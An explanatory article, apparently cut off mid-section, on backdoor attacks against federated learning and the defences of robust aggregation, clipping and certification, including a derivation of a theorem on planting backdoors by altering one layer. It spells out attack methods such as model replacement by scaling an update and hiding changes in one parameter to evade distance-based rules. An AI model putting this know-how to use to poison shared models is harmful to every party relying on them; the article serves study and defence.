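# Backdoors in overparameterised federated models: why robust aggregation can miss them and how far certification can go

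## Federated learning, backdoors and two kinds of defence

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which merges them into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. Its uses now include next-word prediction on Android keyboards, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models of hospital records and fraud detection across banks, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

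This privacy makes the model harder to secure, because nobody but the owner can check the data. A system open to millions of phones will probably include some that an attacker controls. The attacker can try to plant a backdoor, which makes everyone's copy of the model give wrong answers on inputs the attacker chooses. Researchers disagree about whether a defender can keep backdoors out and whether anyone can prove that a model has none.

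### One round of federated averaging

Each party that holds private data is called a client, and the coordinator is called the server. In each round of training, the server sends the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to a random sample of clients. Each chosen client runs gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error on its own data, and returns the result. A client's update is the model it returns minus the model it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the old model.

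In symbols, let w be the current model, wᵢ the model that client i returns, nᵢ the number of training examples on client i, and N the total number of examples across the sampled clients. The new model is

w + Σᵢ (nᵢ/N)(wᵢ − w)

This is federated averaging. A common variant gives every client the same weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, uses that variant because a hostile client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

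Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit classifiers, each trained on 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it fitted the full training set better than either network alone. Federated averaging starts every round from a shared model, so it matches the second case.

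Honest clients still send different updates, because one person's messages are a poor sample of everyone's. The extent to which clients differ is the system's heterogeneity, and the typical distance between honest clients' updates is the honest spread. Both matter for defence, because a hostile update can go unnoticed among honest updates that already differ.

### What secure aggregation hides

An update contains less information than the data used to compute it, but it can still reveal a lot about the user. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a keyboard model in which some parameters each correspond to a single word and change only if the user typed it. Anyone who reads the update can list words the user recently typed. They proposed secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the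 server learn the sum of the updates and nothing more about any one of them.

The core of the protocol is random masks that cancel out. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 31 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the number to its value, and the other subtracts it.

- A sends 4 + 31 − 12 = 23.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 5 = −19.
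- C sends 2 + 12 − 5 = 9.

The three messages add up to 13, the same as the senders' values (4 + 7 + 2), but no single message reveals its sender's value. The full protocol masks every parameter this way and uses wrap-around arithmetic so that each message looks uniformly random. It can recover the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop out.

This makes defence harder, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot pick out a strange one, trace its sender or compute a median, which requires the separate values. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) bases much of its argument on this limitation.

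Practice has since changed in at least one large deployment. Google's older keyboard system relied on secure aggregation and a successor protocol, Willow. In the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and training runs inside trusted execution environments, server processors that hide their contents from the operator. The operator sees only what a publicly logged program releases. Because training no longer happens on the phone, a hostile phone can corrupt the data it uploads but cannot submit its own model update. So far Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

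### What a backdoor is

Some attackers try to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. Researchers usually study the worst case, in which a hostile client may send anything, as Byzantine attacks. A backdoor, by contrast, is behaviour planted during training that makes a model err on chosen inputs while it performs normally on others.

Any routine test will reveal a general loss of accuracy. As Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, a backdoor is harder to find because the defender does not usually know which inputs to test. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that an attack with a narrow aim may also need fewer hostile clients than one on the whole model. Because ordinary accuracy can miss a backdoor, experiments report two figures, both of which the attacker wants to be high.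 Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and backdoor accuracy is the share of backdoor inputs that receive the attacker's label.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly at test time so that a trained model misclassifies them. Adversarial examples exploit the model's existing decision boundaries, while an attacker who plants a backdoor changes those boundaries during training.

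An attacker activates the oldest kind of backdoor with a trigger, a pattern added to the input, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image. The attacker must therefore interfere both during training and when the model is in use. A semantic backdoor avoids the second step because it responds to a feature that some unmodified inputs already have. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, and a word predictor to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

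One of these backdoors, which relied on green cars, faded faster than another, which relied on a striped wall behind the car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that honest clients held images similar to the green cars and so trained the error away. An edge-case backdoor avoids this kind of correction by using unmodified natural inputs that are rare in both the training and the test data, so few honest clients hold examples that would correct it. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) defines an edge-case set as labelled examples whose inputs each have a probability of at most some small p under the input distribution. It excludes inputs with zero probability because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect. In one of the paper's tests, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, the attacker took sevens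 from old Swedish church records, in handwriting unlike that of the training set, and labelled them as ones.

### What the attacker controls

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the training data on its own clients, which then run the standard training procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker can send the server any update it likes. Model poisoning gives the attacker more power, and it is realistic wherever training runs on a device that the attacker owns or has infected.

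The number of hostile clients also matters. In 875 training runs, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting a trigger among them so that each trains on one piece. Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with equal tuning, changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Researchers had believed for years that splitting the trigger was better for an attacker with several clients, but the paper found that earlier comparisons had set one attacker with the whole trigger against several with the pieces, which changed both factors at once. The new experiments cover only patch triggers in image classification, but they suggest that a limit on the number of hostile clients is a sensible basis for a guarantee.

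### How one client can replace the average

Honest updates usually outweigh an ordinary poisoned one. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how a model-poisoning attacker can get round this with a method they called model replacement.

For example, an attacker might be one of ten equally weighted clients training a model in which one parameter is currently 5. Training has nearly converged, so the nine honest updates roughly cancel. The attacker has privately trained a backdoored model in which this parameter is 8. If it sends the plain update of +3, the average moves by 0.3 and the parameter becomes 5.3, so most of the backdoor is lost. If it multiplies the update by ten and sends +30, the average moves by 3 and the parameter becomes 8. Scaling the update to every parameter in this way replaces the shared model with the attacker's. With unequal weights, the scaling factor is N/nᵢ, the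 inverse of the attacker's weight in the average.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one hostile client in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. The backdoor then gradually weakened as honest training continued. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, 8 hostile clients were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 400.

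Wang and colleagues point out that model replacement requires a model close to convergence and an attacker with near-perfect knowledge of quantities such as the number of users. The second requirement matters less, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues still obtained high backdoor accuracy with a smaller scaling factor, and an attacker can find a workable factor by raising it round by round. The first is a real obstacle, because honest updates are still large in early rounds and soon overwrite the backdoor. But the obvious weakness of model replacement is the size of the update it needs, which the simplest defences target.

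### The main defences

Robust aggregation combines clients' updates using a rule that limits how much a minority of clients can change the result. Here, u₁, …, uₙ are the n updates in a round, and f is the number of hostile clients the server is meant to withstand. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) describes several of the rules below.

- Norm clipping shrinks any update whose length exceeds a bound M. The server replaces uᵢ with uᵢ / max(1, ‖uᵢ‖/M) and then averages as usual.
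- Added noise usually accompanies clipping. The server adds small random Gaussian numbers to the combined result, to blur whatever a few clients contributed. Papers often call this weak differential privacy, because the noise is too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee.
- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and returns the middle of the n proposed values.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately, drops the f largest and f smallest values, and averages the rest.
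- The geometric median is the point v that minimises Σᵢ ‖v − uᵢ‖, the total distance to all the updates. Its best-known federated version is RFA, short for robust federated averaging.
- Krum gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and returns the single update with the lowest score.
- Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping only one.

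An example with one parameter and five clients shows the difference. Four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose mean is 3, and a hostile client sends 88. The mean of all five is 20, far from any honest client's value, while the median is 3. If the hostile client sends 8,888 instead, the mean rises to 1,780 and the median stays at 3. The other rules also give results within the honest clients' range. The trimmed mean with f = 1 gives about 3.7, clipping at 6 gives 3.6, and Krum picks 2.

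The hostile client still has some influence, because its choice of value can put the median anywhere between 2 and 3. If the honest clients had instead sent −10, −4, 8 and 18, their mean would still be 3, but the hostile client could put the median anywhere between −4 and 8. An attacker can therefore move the median further when the honest clients are heterogeneous and their values are more spread out.

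Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. The honest client that sent 6 may hold unusual data that the model needs, and a median largely ignores how far its value is from the others. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum must return +1 or −1, however many clients take part. In a word-prediction experiment without an attacker, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured 16.2% accuracy with median-based aggregation and 19.3% with averaging.

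Researchers designed these rules mostly to make training converge despite Byzantine attacks. But a model can converge, score well on its main task and still contain a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore treat backdoors as a separate question from the one their guarantees address.

### Overparameterised models

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit all its training data. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters. If the training data consist of the single point x = 1, y = 2, infinitely many lines fit perfectly. Two of them are y = 2 and y = −3x + 5, which give 2 and −4 at x = 3. Testing at x = 1 can't distinguish these lines, so whoever chooses the line can give it any value at another point without worsening the fit.

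Large neural networks have far more of this freedom. They can fit training images perfectly even when the labels are random, and Wang and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect bigger models to be easier to backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already suggested that spare capacity leaves room for backdoors, and added that the usual quality measures assess how well a model has learned its main task but not what else it has learned. The line is only an analogy. It shows that a backdoored solution can exist, but not that an attacker can steer federated training towards one.

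### Empirical defences and certificates

Most of the defences above are empirical when researchers use them against backdoors, meaning that they are supported by having withstood the attacks someone has tried. This evidence is useful, but its strength depends on which attacks were tried. Dao and colleagues found that many papers test a new defence against only a few attacks, or a new attack against only a few defences, and that the settings vary so much that results are hard to compare. They also found errors in some of the code. One published attack used pixel values that no valid image could have, and it became much less effective once they corrected this. A faulty experiment can therefore make a defence look weak, and a defence can also look strong because nobody has yet designed an attack with it in mind.

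A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. The size of the largest attack it covers is the certified radius, which may be measured in hostile clients, poisoned examples or the distance by which an attacker moves the data or the model. For instance, a certificate might prove that a classifier would label a given image "stop sign" whatever any three clients had sent during training. It would not cover four clients or a different image, and it would not prove that "stop sign" is the correct label. This is far weaker than a proof that a model contains no backdoor of any kind, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from people using "certification" to mean one or the other.

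This has led to three positions. Wang and colleagues hold that backdoors seem unavoidable in high-capacity models and that a general certificate of their absence is unlikely, though they do not claim that their attacks defeat every defence. Sun and colleagues represent the view that simple robust aggregation is good enough in practice, since clipping and a little noise stopped the attacks they tried with little loss of accuracy. Researchers who work on certificates hold that they can prove particular predictions safe if they first limit what the attacker can do.

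## The case that high-capacity networks cannot be free of backdoors

Wang and colleagues wrote that backdoors "seem to be an unavoidable defect of high-capacity models". Their main support is a theorem linking backdoors to adversarial examples, which they described as a major open problem. They proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can fool a network by altering an input can instead alter the network to get the same wrong answer on the original input. The altered network gives the same outputs as the unaltered one on all the clean data, so no test on that data can distinguish them.

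The theorem applies wherever an attacker can change a model's parameters, including in federated learning, where anyone who controls a client can do so.

### What Theorem 1 states

The theorem concerns fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of parameters called weights. Between layers the network applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. An input's activation vector at a layer is the vector that layer receives when the network processes the input. Wang and colleagues assume that every weight matrix has norm at most 1, so multiplying by it never makes a vector longer.

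The clean inputs are the training data of all the clients. The backdoor inputs are m other inputs, each with a label that the attacker has chosen. The theorem has two conditions:

- For every backdoor input, some perturbation shorter than ε makes the existing network give the attacker's label.
- At some layer, the activation vectors of all the inputs, clean and backdoor together, are linearly independent. This means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

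If both hold, changing the weights of that one layer is enough to plant the backdoor. The new network gives the attacker's label on every backdoor input, with no perturbation, and its old output on every clean input. The size of the change is at most

ε√m / s

where s is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the activation vectors. This number is near zero when the vectors are nearly dependent, and the bound is then too large to be useful.

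A small change helps an attacker because it is easier to get past a defence that limits the length of updates, and because it limits side effects. The theorem guarantees unchanged outputs only on the clean inputs and on inputs whose activation vectors are weighted sums of theirs. On any other input, the layer's output can move by up to the size of the change times the length of the activation vector.

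### Deriving the change to the weights

Let W be the layer's weight matrix and W′ the altered one. Let a(x) be the activation vector of input x at that layer, and let e(x) be the perturbation that fools the network on a backdoor input x. Wang and colleagues look for a W′ that satisfies two sets of equations:

W′a(x) = W a(x) for every clean input x

W′a(x) = W a(x + e(x)) for every backdoor input x

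In effect, the attacker moves the perturbation from the input into the weights. The clean equations keep the layer's output on clean data the same, and because the later layers have not changed, the final output stays the same too. The backdoor equations make the layer respond to the original input as it used to respond to the perturbed one, so the later layers produce the attacker's label, as they did for the perturbed input.

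Writing Δ for the change W′ − W gives

Δa(x) = 0 for every clean input x

Δa(x) = W[a(x + e(x)) − a(x)] for every backdoor input x

A matrix can send linearly independent vectors to any outputs at all, so these equations have a solution. If the layer is wider than the number of inputs, they have infinitely many, and the proof takes the smallest. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the activation vectors. Let E have one column per input, containing a(x + e(x)) − a(x) for a backdoor input and zeros for a clean one. The equations become ΔAᵀ = WE, and the solution with the smallest norm is

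Δ = WE(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

The inverse of AAᵀ exists exactly when the activation vectors are independent.

The upper bound comes from multiplying the norms of the three factors. W has norm at most 1. Neither the earlier layers nor ReLU can increase the distance between two vectors, so each non-zero column of E is shorter than ε. E has m such columns, so its norm is at most ε√m. The remaining factor, (AAᵀ)⁻¹A, has norm 1/s. The product is therefore at most ε√m/s.

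In this proof, independence alone guarantees that a backdoored network exists, and the adversarial examples only show that it is close. The equations can be solved for any right-hand side, so an attacker who wants a plane labelled "truck" could replace the slightly altered plane in the equations with a photograph of a real truck. The solution would still be a backdoor, but ε would be the distance from the plane to the truck, making the bound much weaker. Backdoored networks would therefore still exist if the original network were robust to small perturbations, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that one is nearby. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a related result, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor even if the normal training algorithm never produces adversarial examples.

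### A worked example

One example is a one-layer network that outputs a single score. A positive score means "plane" and a negative score means "truck". The weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0.1), and the score is the sum of each weight times the matching input value.

The clean inputs are (1, 0, 0), which scores 0.5, and (0, 1, 0), which scores −0.5. A rare input, (0, 0, 1), scores 0.1, so the network correctly classifies it as a plane. Adding the perturbation (−0.2, 0.2, 0) lowers that score by 0.2, to −0.1, so the network classifies it as a truck.

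The attacker can get the same result without altering the input by changing the third weight from 0.1 to −0.1. The rare input then scores −0.1. Both clean inputs have a zero in the third position, so their scores stay at 0.5 and −0.5. The weights change by 0.2, which is within the theorem's bound of 0.283. The bound equals the length of the perturbation here because there is only one backdoor input and the three input vectors are perpendicular with length 1, which makes s equal to 1.

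Now suppose the rare input is (0.995, 0, 0.1), which is almost the same as the clean input (1, 0, 0). The attacker still cannot change the first two weights without changing the clean scores, so lowering the new input's score by 0.2 requires changing the third weight by 2, ten times as much as before. Even that would not change the label, because this input starts with a score of about 0.51.

### Why rare inputs are easier to backdoor

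The theorem also gives a lower bound on the change, which explains this difference. Take a backdoor input x and a clean input x′, and subtract the clean equation from the backdoor one:

Δ[a(x) − a(x′)] = W[a(x + e(x)) − a(x)]

The right-hand side is the shift that the attacker needs in the layer's output. If x and x′ have similar activation vectors, Δ must turn a short vector into that shift, so Δ must be large. Its norm is at least the size of the shift divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. (The printed theorem has the whole perturbed output in place of the shift, but the proof supports only the shift.)

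The table compares the bounds with the changes in the example, for the same shift of 0.2.

| Rare input | Smallest singular value | Lower bound | Change needed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| (0.995, 0, 0.1) | 0.07 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With a single backdoor input, the smallest possible change is exactly the required shift divided by the distance from the input's activation vector to the span of the clean activation vectors (the set of all their weighted sums). That distance is 1 for (0, 0, 1) and 0.1 for (0.995, 0, 0.1). A good backdoor input is therefore one that the layer represents using directions that clean data do not use.

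Wang and colleagues take the lower bound as support for edge-case backdoors, since a rare input is less likely to resemble anything in the clean data. This is reasonable, but the bound depends on the distance between activation vectors, and an input can be rare without being distant. A plane from an unusual airline may produce much the same activations as any other plane. The bound also covers only changes that leave every clean output unchanged, and an attacker who tolerates small differences in those outputs may need a smaller change.

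### Whether the independence condition holds

A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper doubted that activation vectors are independent in practice. The reviewer pointed out that these vectors tend to be highly correlated and to occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has, which would make the upper bound vacuous.

They replied with a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network with a layer of 2,000 units and picked 1,000 images at random. The raw images had rank 574, meaning only 574 of them were linearly independent. After the first layer, the activation vectors had rank 1,000, so all were linearly independent.

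This shows that the condition can hold, and that a wide layer can make dependent inputs independent. But the reply gave only the rank, which shows that the smallest singular value is above zero but not how far above. If it is tiny, the guaranteed backdoor could be very far from the honest model. The test also used 1,000 images, while MNIST has 60,000 for training. At most 2,000 vectors of length 2,000 can be independent, so the condition must fail in that layer on the full training set.

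It also fails in the paper's main image experiment, which uses the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network's one fully connected layer receives 512 numbers per image, so at most 512 of the 50,000 activation vectors can be independent. The other layers are convolutional and receive at most 16,384 numbers per image, which is also too few. The proof also requires an attacker to choose each entry of the full matrix separately, which is impossible in convolutional layers because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* (2017), which studies a different property of wide layers, left open the extension from full to sparse connections.

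An attacker could apply the theorem to a smaller clean set, such as 400 of its own images. The condition might then hold, but the theorem would protect the outputs only on those 400 images.

### What an attacker can do without full independence

A network that fails the condition can still be backdoored, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, adding a third clean input, (0, 1, 1), which scores −0.4, uses up the spare capacity, since four vectors in three dimensions cannot be independent. Keeping the first two clean scores fixed prevents the first two weights from changing. Keeping the third score fixed then prevents the third weight from changing, so the exact construction has no solution.

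But an attacker only needs to preserve the labels, not the scores. If the third weight changes from 0.1 to −0.1 as before, the score of (0, 1, 1) moves from −0.4 to −0.6, which still means "truck". All three clean inputs keep their labels, and the backdoor works.

This can also fail. Suppose the clean data instead include (0.1, 0, 1) and (−0.1, 0, 1), both planes. The original weights give them scores of 0.15 and 0.05. The rare input (0, 0, 1) is halfway between them, so its score is always the average of theirs, and no choice of weights can make it negative while both of theirs stay positive. A network with more layers could separate the rare input from the other two. Whether a backdoor exists therefore depends on how much the network can do beyond fitting its clean data, which is why Wang and colleagues speak of high-capacity models.

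Even the exact construction works under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. The clean activation vectors may depend linearly on one another, because their equations all require the change to have no effect and so never conflict. Only the backdoor vectors have to be independent, both of one another and of the span of the clean ones. The reviewer's observation therefore partly helps the attacker. If 50,000 clean images used only 300 of a layer's 512 dimensions, the other 212 would be free for a backdoor. The attacker would still need inputs whose activation vectors extend into those dimensions, and the vector for a natural photograph may extend into them very little.

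A network with enough spare capacity to fit any labels can also fit the attacker's, so some setting of its weights contains the backdoor. Theorem 1 is not needed to show this, but it does show that such a setting may be close to the honest one, which matters more for defence.

### Other evidence that backdoored models are close

Experiments suggest that backdoored networks can lie close to trained ones in weight space even when the theorem's conditions are not met. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) started from trained vision and language models and searched for backdoors while limiting how far each weight could move. In several applications, the search succeeded with a very small average relative change in the weights. However, these backdoors used triggers, and the attacker could choose a convenient one.

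Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, found that an attacker does not even have to limit how far the model moves. When they continued training a trained model on backdoor data, it nearly always ended close to where it started. In one test on CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network and only 640 images, backdoor accuracy reached 97.6%, while main-task accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.6%.

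They explain this using the curvature of the clean loss, the network's error on clean data. At the end of normal training, the weights sit near the bottom of a valley in this loss. Adding a small proportion η of backdoor data moves the bottom by approximately

−ηH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the backdoor data and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the valley curves in each direction. A given pull from the backdoor data moves the weights furthest in directions where the valley is nearly flat, and these are also the directions in which moving does least harm to clean accuracy. In the case of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues argue that the required change is small if the trigger is strong and uses features that vary little in clean data. Their examples are the blank corner of an image and a rare word.

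This is much the same idea as Theorem 1. In the worked example, the clean loss is completely flat in the direction of the third weight, because neither of the original clean inputs uses it. H then has no inverse, so the formula fails in the extreme case that Theorem 1 handles. It works better where clean data constrain every direction at least slightly. Without the unnecessary part of the exact construction's condition, neither argument requires there to be fewer clean activation vectors than dimensions in the layer.

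### Whether an attacker can reach a backdoored model

Theorem 1 proves that a backdoored model exists near the honest one, but not that an attacker who controls a few clients can steer federated training to it. The attacker does not set the weights directly, and honest clients keep changing them.

This gap is small under plain averaging because, once training has nearly converged, an attacker can use model replacement to install a model it has computed. The gap matters when the server limits what each client can contribute, or when the attacker can corrupt only its own data.

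Moving the weights any fraction of the way from W to W′ leaves the clean outputs unchanged, because the full change has no effect on clean activation vectors and neither does any fraction of it. An attacker could therefore approach the backdoored model in small steps without raising the clean loss. For the same reason, gradients from clean data do not push the weights back along that line. This holds only while the other layers stay fixed. In real training, honest updates alter the earlier layers, which changes the activation vectors, and the move towards W′ can then affect clean outputs.

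*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) proves a more general result, which covers models that are further apart. In certain networks that have a layer with more neurons than there are training examples, a path of low training loss connects any two models whose training loss is low. Such a path would connect a clean model to a backdoored one if both fit the clean data. But the result requires the same unrealistic width as Theorem 1, and it excludes ordinary ReLU. It also doesn't show how an attacker could find the path or make the server follow it.

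#### Attackers who can only corrupt data

An attacker limited to data poisoning faces a further obstacle. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied which models an attacker can produce by adding poisoned examples to a centralised training set. On MNIST, directly overwriting the weights with a relative change of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. An existing poisoning attack that added 3% poisoned data changed the weights by at least as much but lowered accuracy by less than 3 points.

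Training can settle only where the total gradient is zero, so to hold the model at a chosen target, the poisoned examples must cancel the gradient from the clean data. In logistic regression, one poisoned example can contribute at most about 0.28 in the relevant direction, however extreme it is. If the clean examples contribute an average of 0.14 in the opposite direction, the attacker needs at least half as many poisoned examples as clean ones to produce the target model.

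For the targets they tested on three image datasets, Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds of roughly 1 to 2.5 poisoned examples per clean one, which few attackers could supply. The thresholds were this high because the targets were models with badly damaged accuracy, where the clean data's gradient is large. If an attacker instead creates a backdoored model from Theorem 1 by altering only the final layer, the clean activation vectors and outputs stay the same, and so does the clean data's gradient at that layer. After normal training this gradient is close to zero, so the threshold is too. The threshold therefore does little to rule out backdoors, though exceeding it does not guarantee that an attack on a neural network will succeed.

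In practice, poisoning still fails quite often, even when the attacker wants to change just one prediction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10, trying to get each of 100 plane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker knew the whole training set-up and could imperceptibly change 1% of the training images. The average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

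Xu and colleagues found that they could predict which attacks would be hard without running any. One predictor was how consistently a clean network classified the target image during training. For images it classified consistently, attacks succeeded as little as 47% of the time for some target classes, compared with 94% for images it often got wrong. Another predictor was how far the clean weights must move, in a single gradient step, before the network gives the attacker's label. This distance is loosely similar to the one in Theorem 1. Attacks were easier when it was shorter, which suggests that an attacker benefits in practice when a backdoored model is close to the clean one. Xu and colleagues did not test trigger backdoors or federated training, and their attacker could not mislabel images, whereas a hostile client can.

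#### Attackers facing robust aggregation

An attacker who can send any update must still get it past the server's aggregation rule. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argued in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that large models make this easier. The robust rules available at the time guaranteed convergence, but a large network can converge to many different solutions, some much worse than others, and an attacker can influence which one it reaches without preventing convergence.

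The number of parameters matters because many robust rules compare whole updates by distance. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters. The distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000, which is 10. A hostile update could be the same distance from an honest one by differing by 10 in a single parameter and matching it in all the others. That distance would look ordinary under the rule, even though the difference in that parameter is a thousand times larger than the difference between the honest updates.

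This gives the attacker a way to steer training, which Theorem 1 does not, and it gets stronger as models grow. But it doesn't show that a backdoor lies in a direction the attacker can exploit. El Mhamdi and colleagues also improved on the rule with a new one, Bulyan, which they proved shrinks the attacker's leeway in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. In their experiments, training with Bulyan converged as if only honest clients had taken part.

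Evidence that attackers can steer federated training to an edge-case backdoor therefore has to come from experiments. Wang and colleagues attacked several defences with considerable success, but their experiments leave open whether some other defence would stop the attacks. Theorem 1 is compatible with such a defence, because a server does not have to eliminate every backdoored model near the honest one if it can keep training from reaching them.

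## The case that clipping and robust aggregation are enough

Defenders of clipping and robust aggregation argue that these methods need little compute and can stop hostile clients from steering training to a backdoored model. They point to experiments in which clipping stopped backdoors, and to theorems that bound how much a hostile minority can affect training. They also argue that real systems contain very few hostile clients.

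### An experiment with 3,383 writers

In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested clipping on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each treated as a client with about 100 images. The server sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read 7s by selected writers as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s of the same kind, which earlier experiments had not allowed.

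Sun and colleagues tested a hostile client that took part in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients being hostile, and one that took part in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33%. Backdoor accuracy depended heavily on this share and fell when it was below 1%. They also varied the number of writers the attacker targeted, trying 10, 20, 30 and 50, and found that larger numbers made the backdoor harder to plant. They reasoned that with more targets, a network of fixed size has to learn more exceptions without losing main-task accuracy, and honest clients hold more images that correct the error. They left open how a network's capacity affects backdoors, which Wang and colleagues studied a year later.

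In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so a clipping bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. The attacker knew the bound and sent updates of exactly that length, but the server averaged 30 clients, so each such update could move the model by only 0.1. The bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A bound of 5, which let the attacker move the model by 0.17 per round, did not stop the attack by itself, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened the backdoor with little effect on accuracy.

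According to *MARS* (2025), which proposes a different defence, methods like clipping assume that the best parameters for the backdoor are far from those for the main task, so hostile updates have to be long. Evidence that backdoored models often lie close to clean ones counts against this assumption. Clipping also limits only how fast the attacker can move the model. At 0.1 per round, a hostile client in every round could move it by 10 in 100 rounds if nothing pushed it back.

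In this experiment, honest clients held correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so their updates worked against the backdoor. The result is therefore good evidence that clipping works when honest data covers the backdoor inputs, but weaker evidence that it works against edge-case backdoors, which use inputs that few honest clients hold. Sun and colleagues claimed success only against known attacks, suggested that an attacker might design a better update within the bound, and gave no rule for choosing the bound.

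Clipping has a practical advantage over a median because it can work with secure aggregation. A client can prove cryptographically that its update is short enough without revealing the update. In 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this, but Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Hammer and Anvil* that zero-knowledge proofs now make it efficient.

### What makes an aggregation rule robust

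An experiment covers only the attacks in it, so theorists have looked for limits that hold whatever hostile clients send. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a standard for this in *Learning from History*. Suppose a fraction δ of the updates is hostile, and the expected squared distance between any two honest updates is at most h², where h is the honest spread. A rule is a robust aggregator if, for every δ up to some maximum below one half,

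E‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ c δ h²

where c is a constant that depends on the rule. The rule must return the honest mean exactly if there are no hostile clients, or if all honest clients send the same update. Otherwise its error may grow with the share of hostile clients and with the honest spread.

A rule can meet this standard in the simple case where no honest update is longer than h. The server clips every update to length h and takes the average. Clipping leaves the honest updates unchanged and limits the combined contribution of the hostile ones to δh, which is a twentieth of h if 5% of clients are hostile. Real updates are harder to handle because only their typical distance has a limit, so a few honest ones may be very long. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that in general no rule can guarantee a squared error smaller than the order of δh².

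The median and Krum fail the standard because they can miss the mean even without an attacker, as the earlier example of clients sending +1 or −1 showed. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, repaired them by having the server sort the updates into random groups, average each group, and apply the rule to the averages. With groups of two, the expected squared distance between honest averages halves, but the share of corrupted averages can be double the share of hostile clients, because one hostile client corrupts its group's average.

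They tested this on handwritten digits, giving each client images of only one or a few digits. One test had no attacker, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, 5 of 25 clients were hostile and all copied the same honest client, which exaggerated that client's influence. A server cannot filter out such copies without also rejecting the honest client. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

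| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Same, with groups of two | Copying attack | Same, with groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
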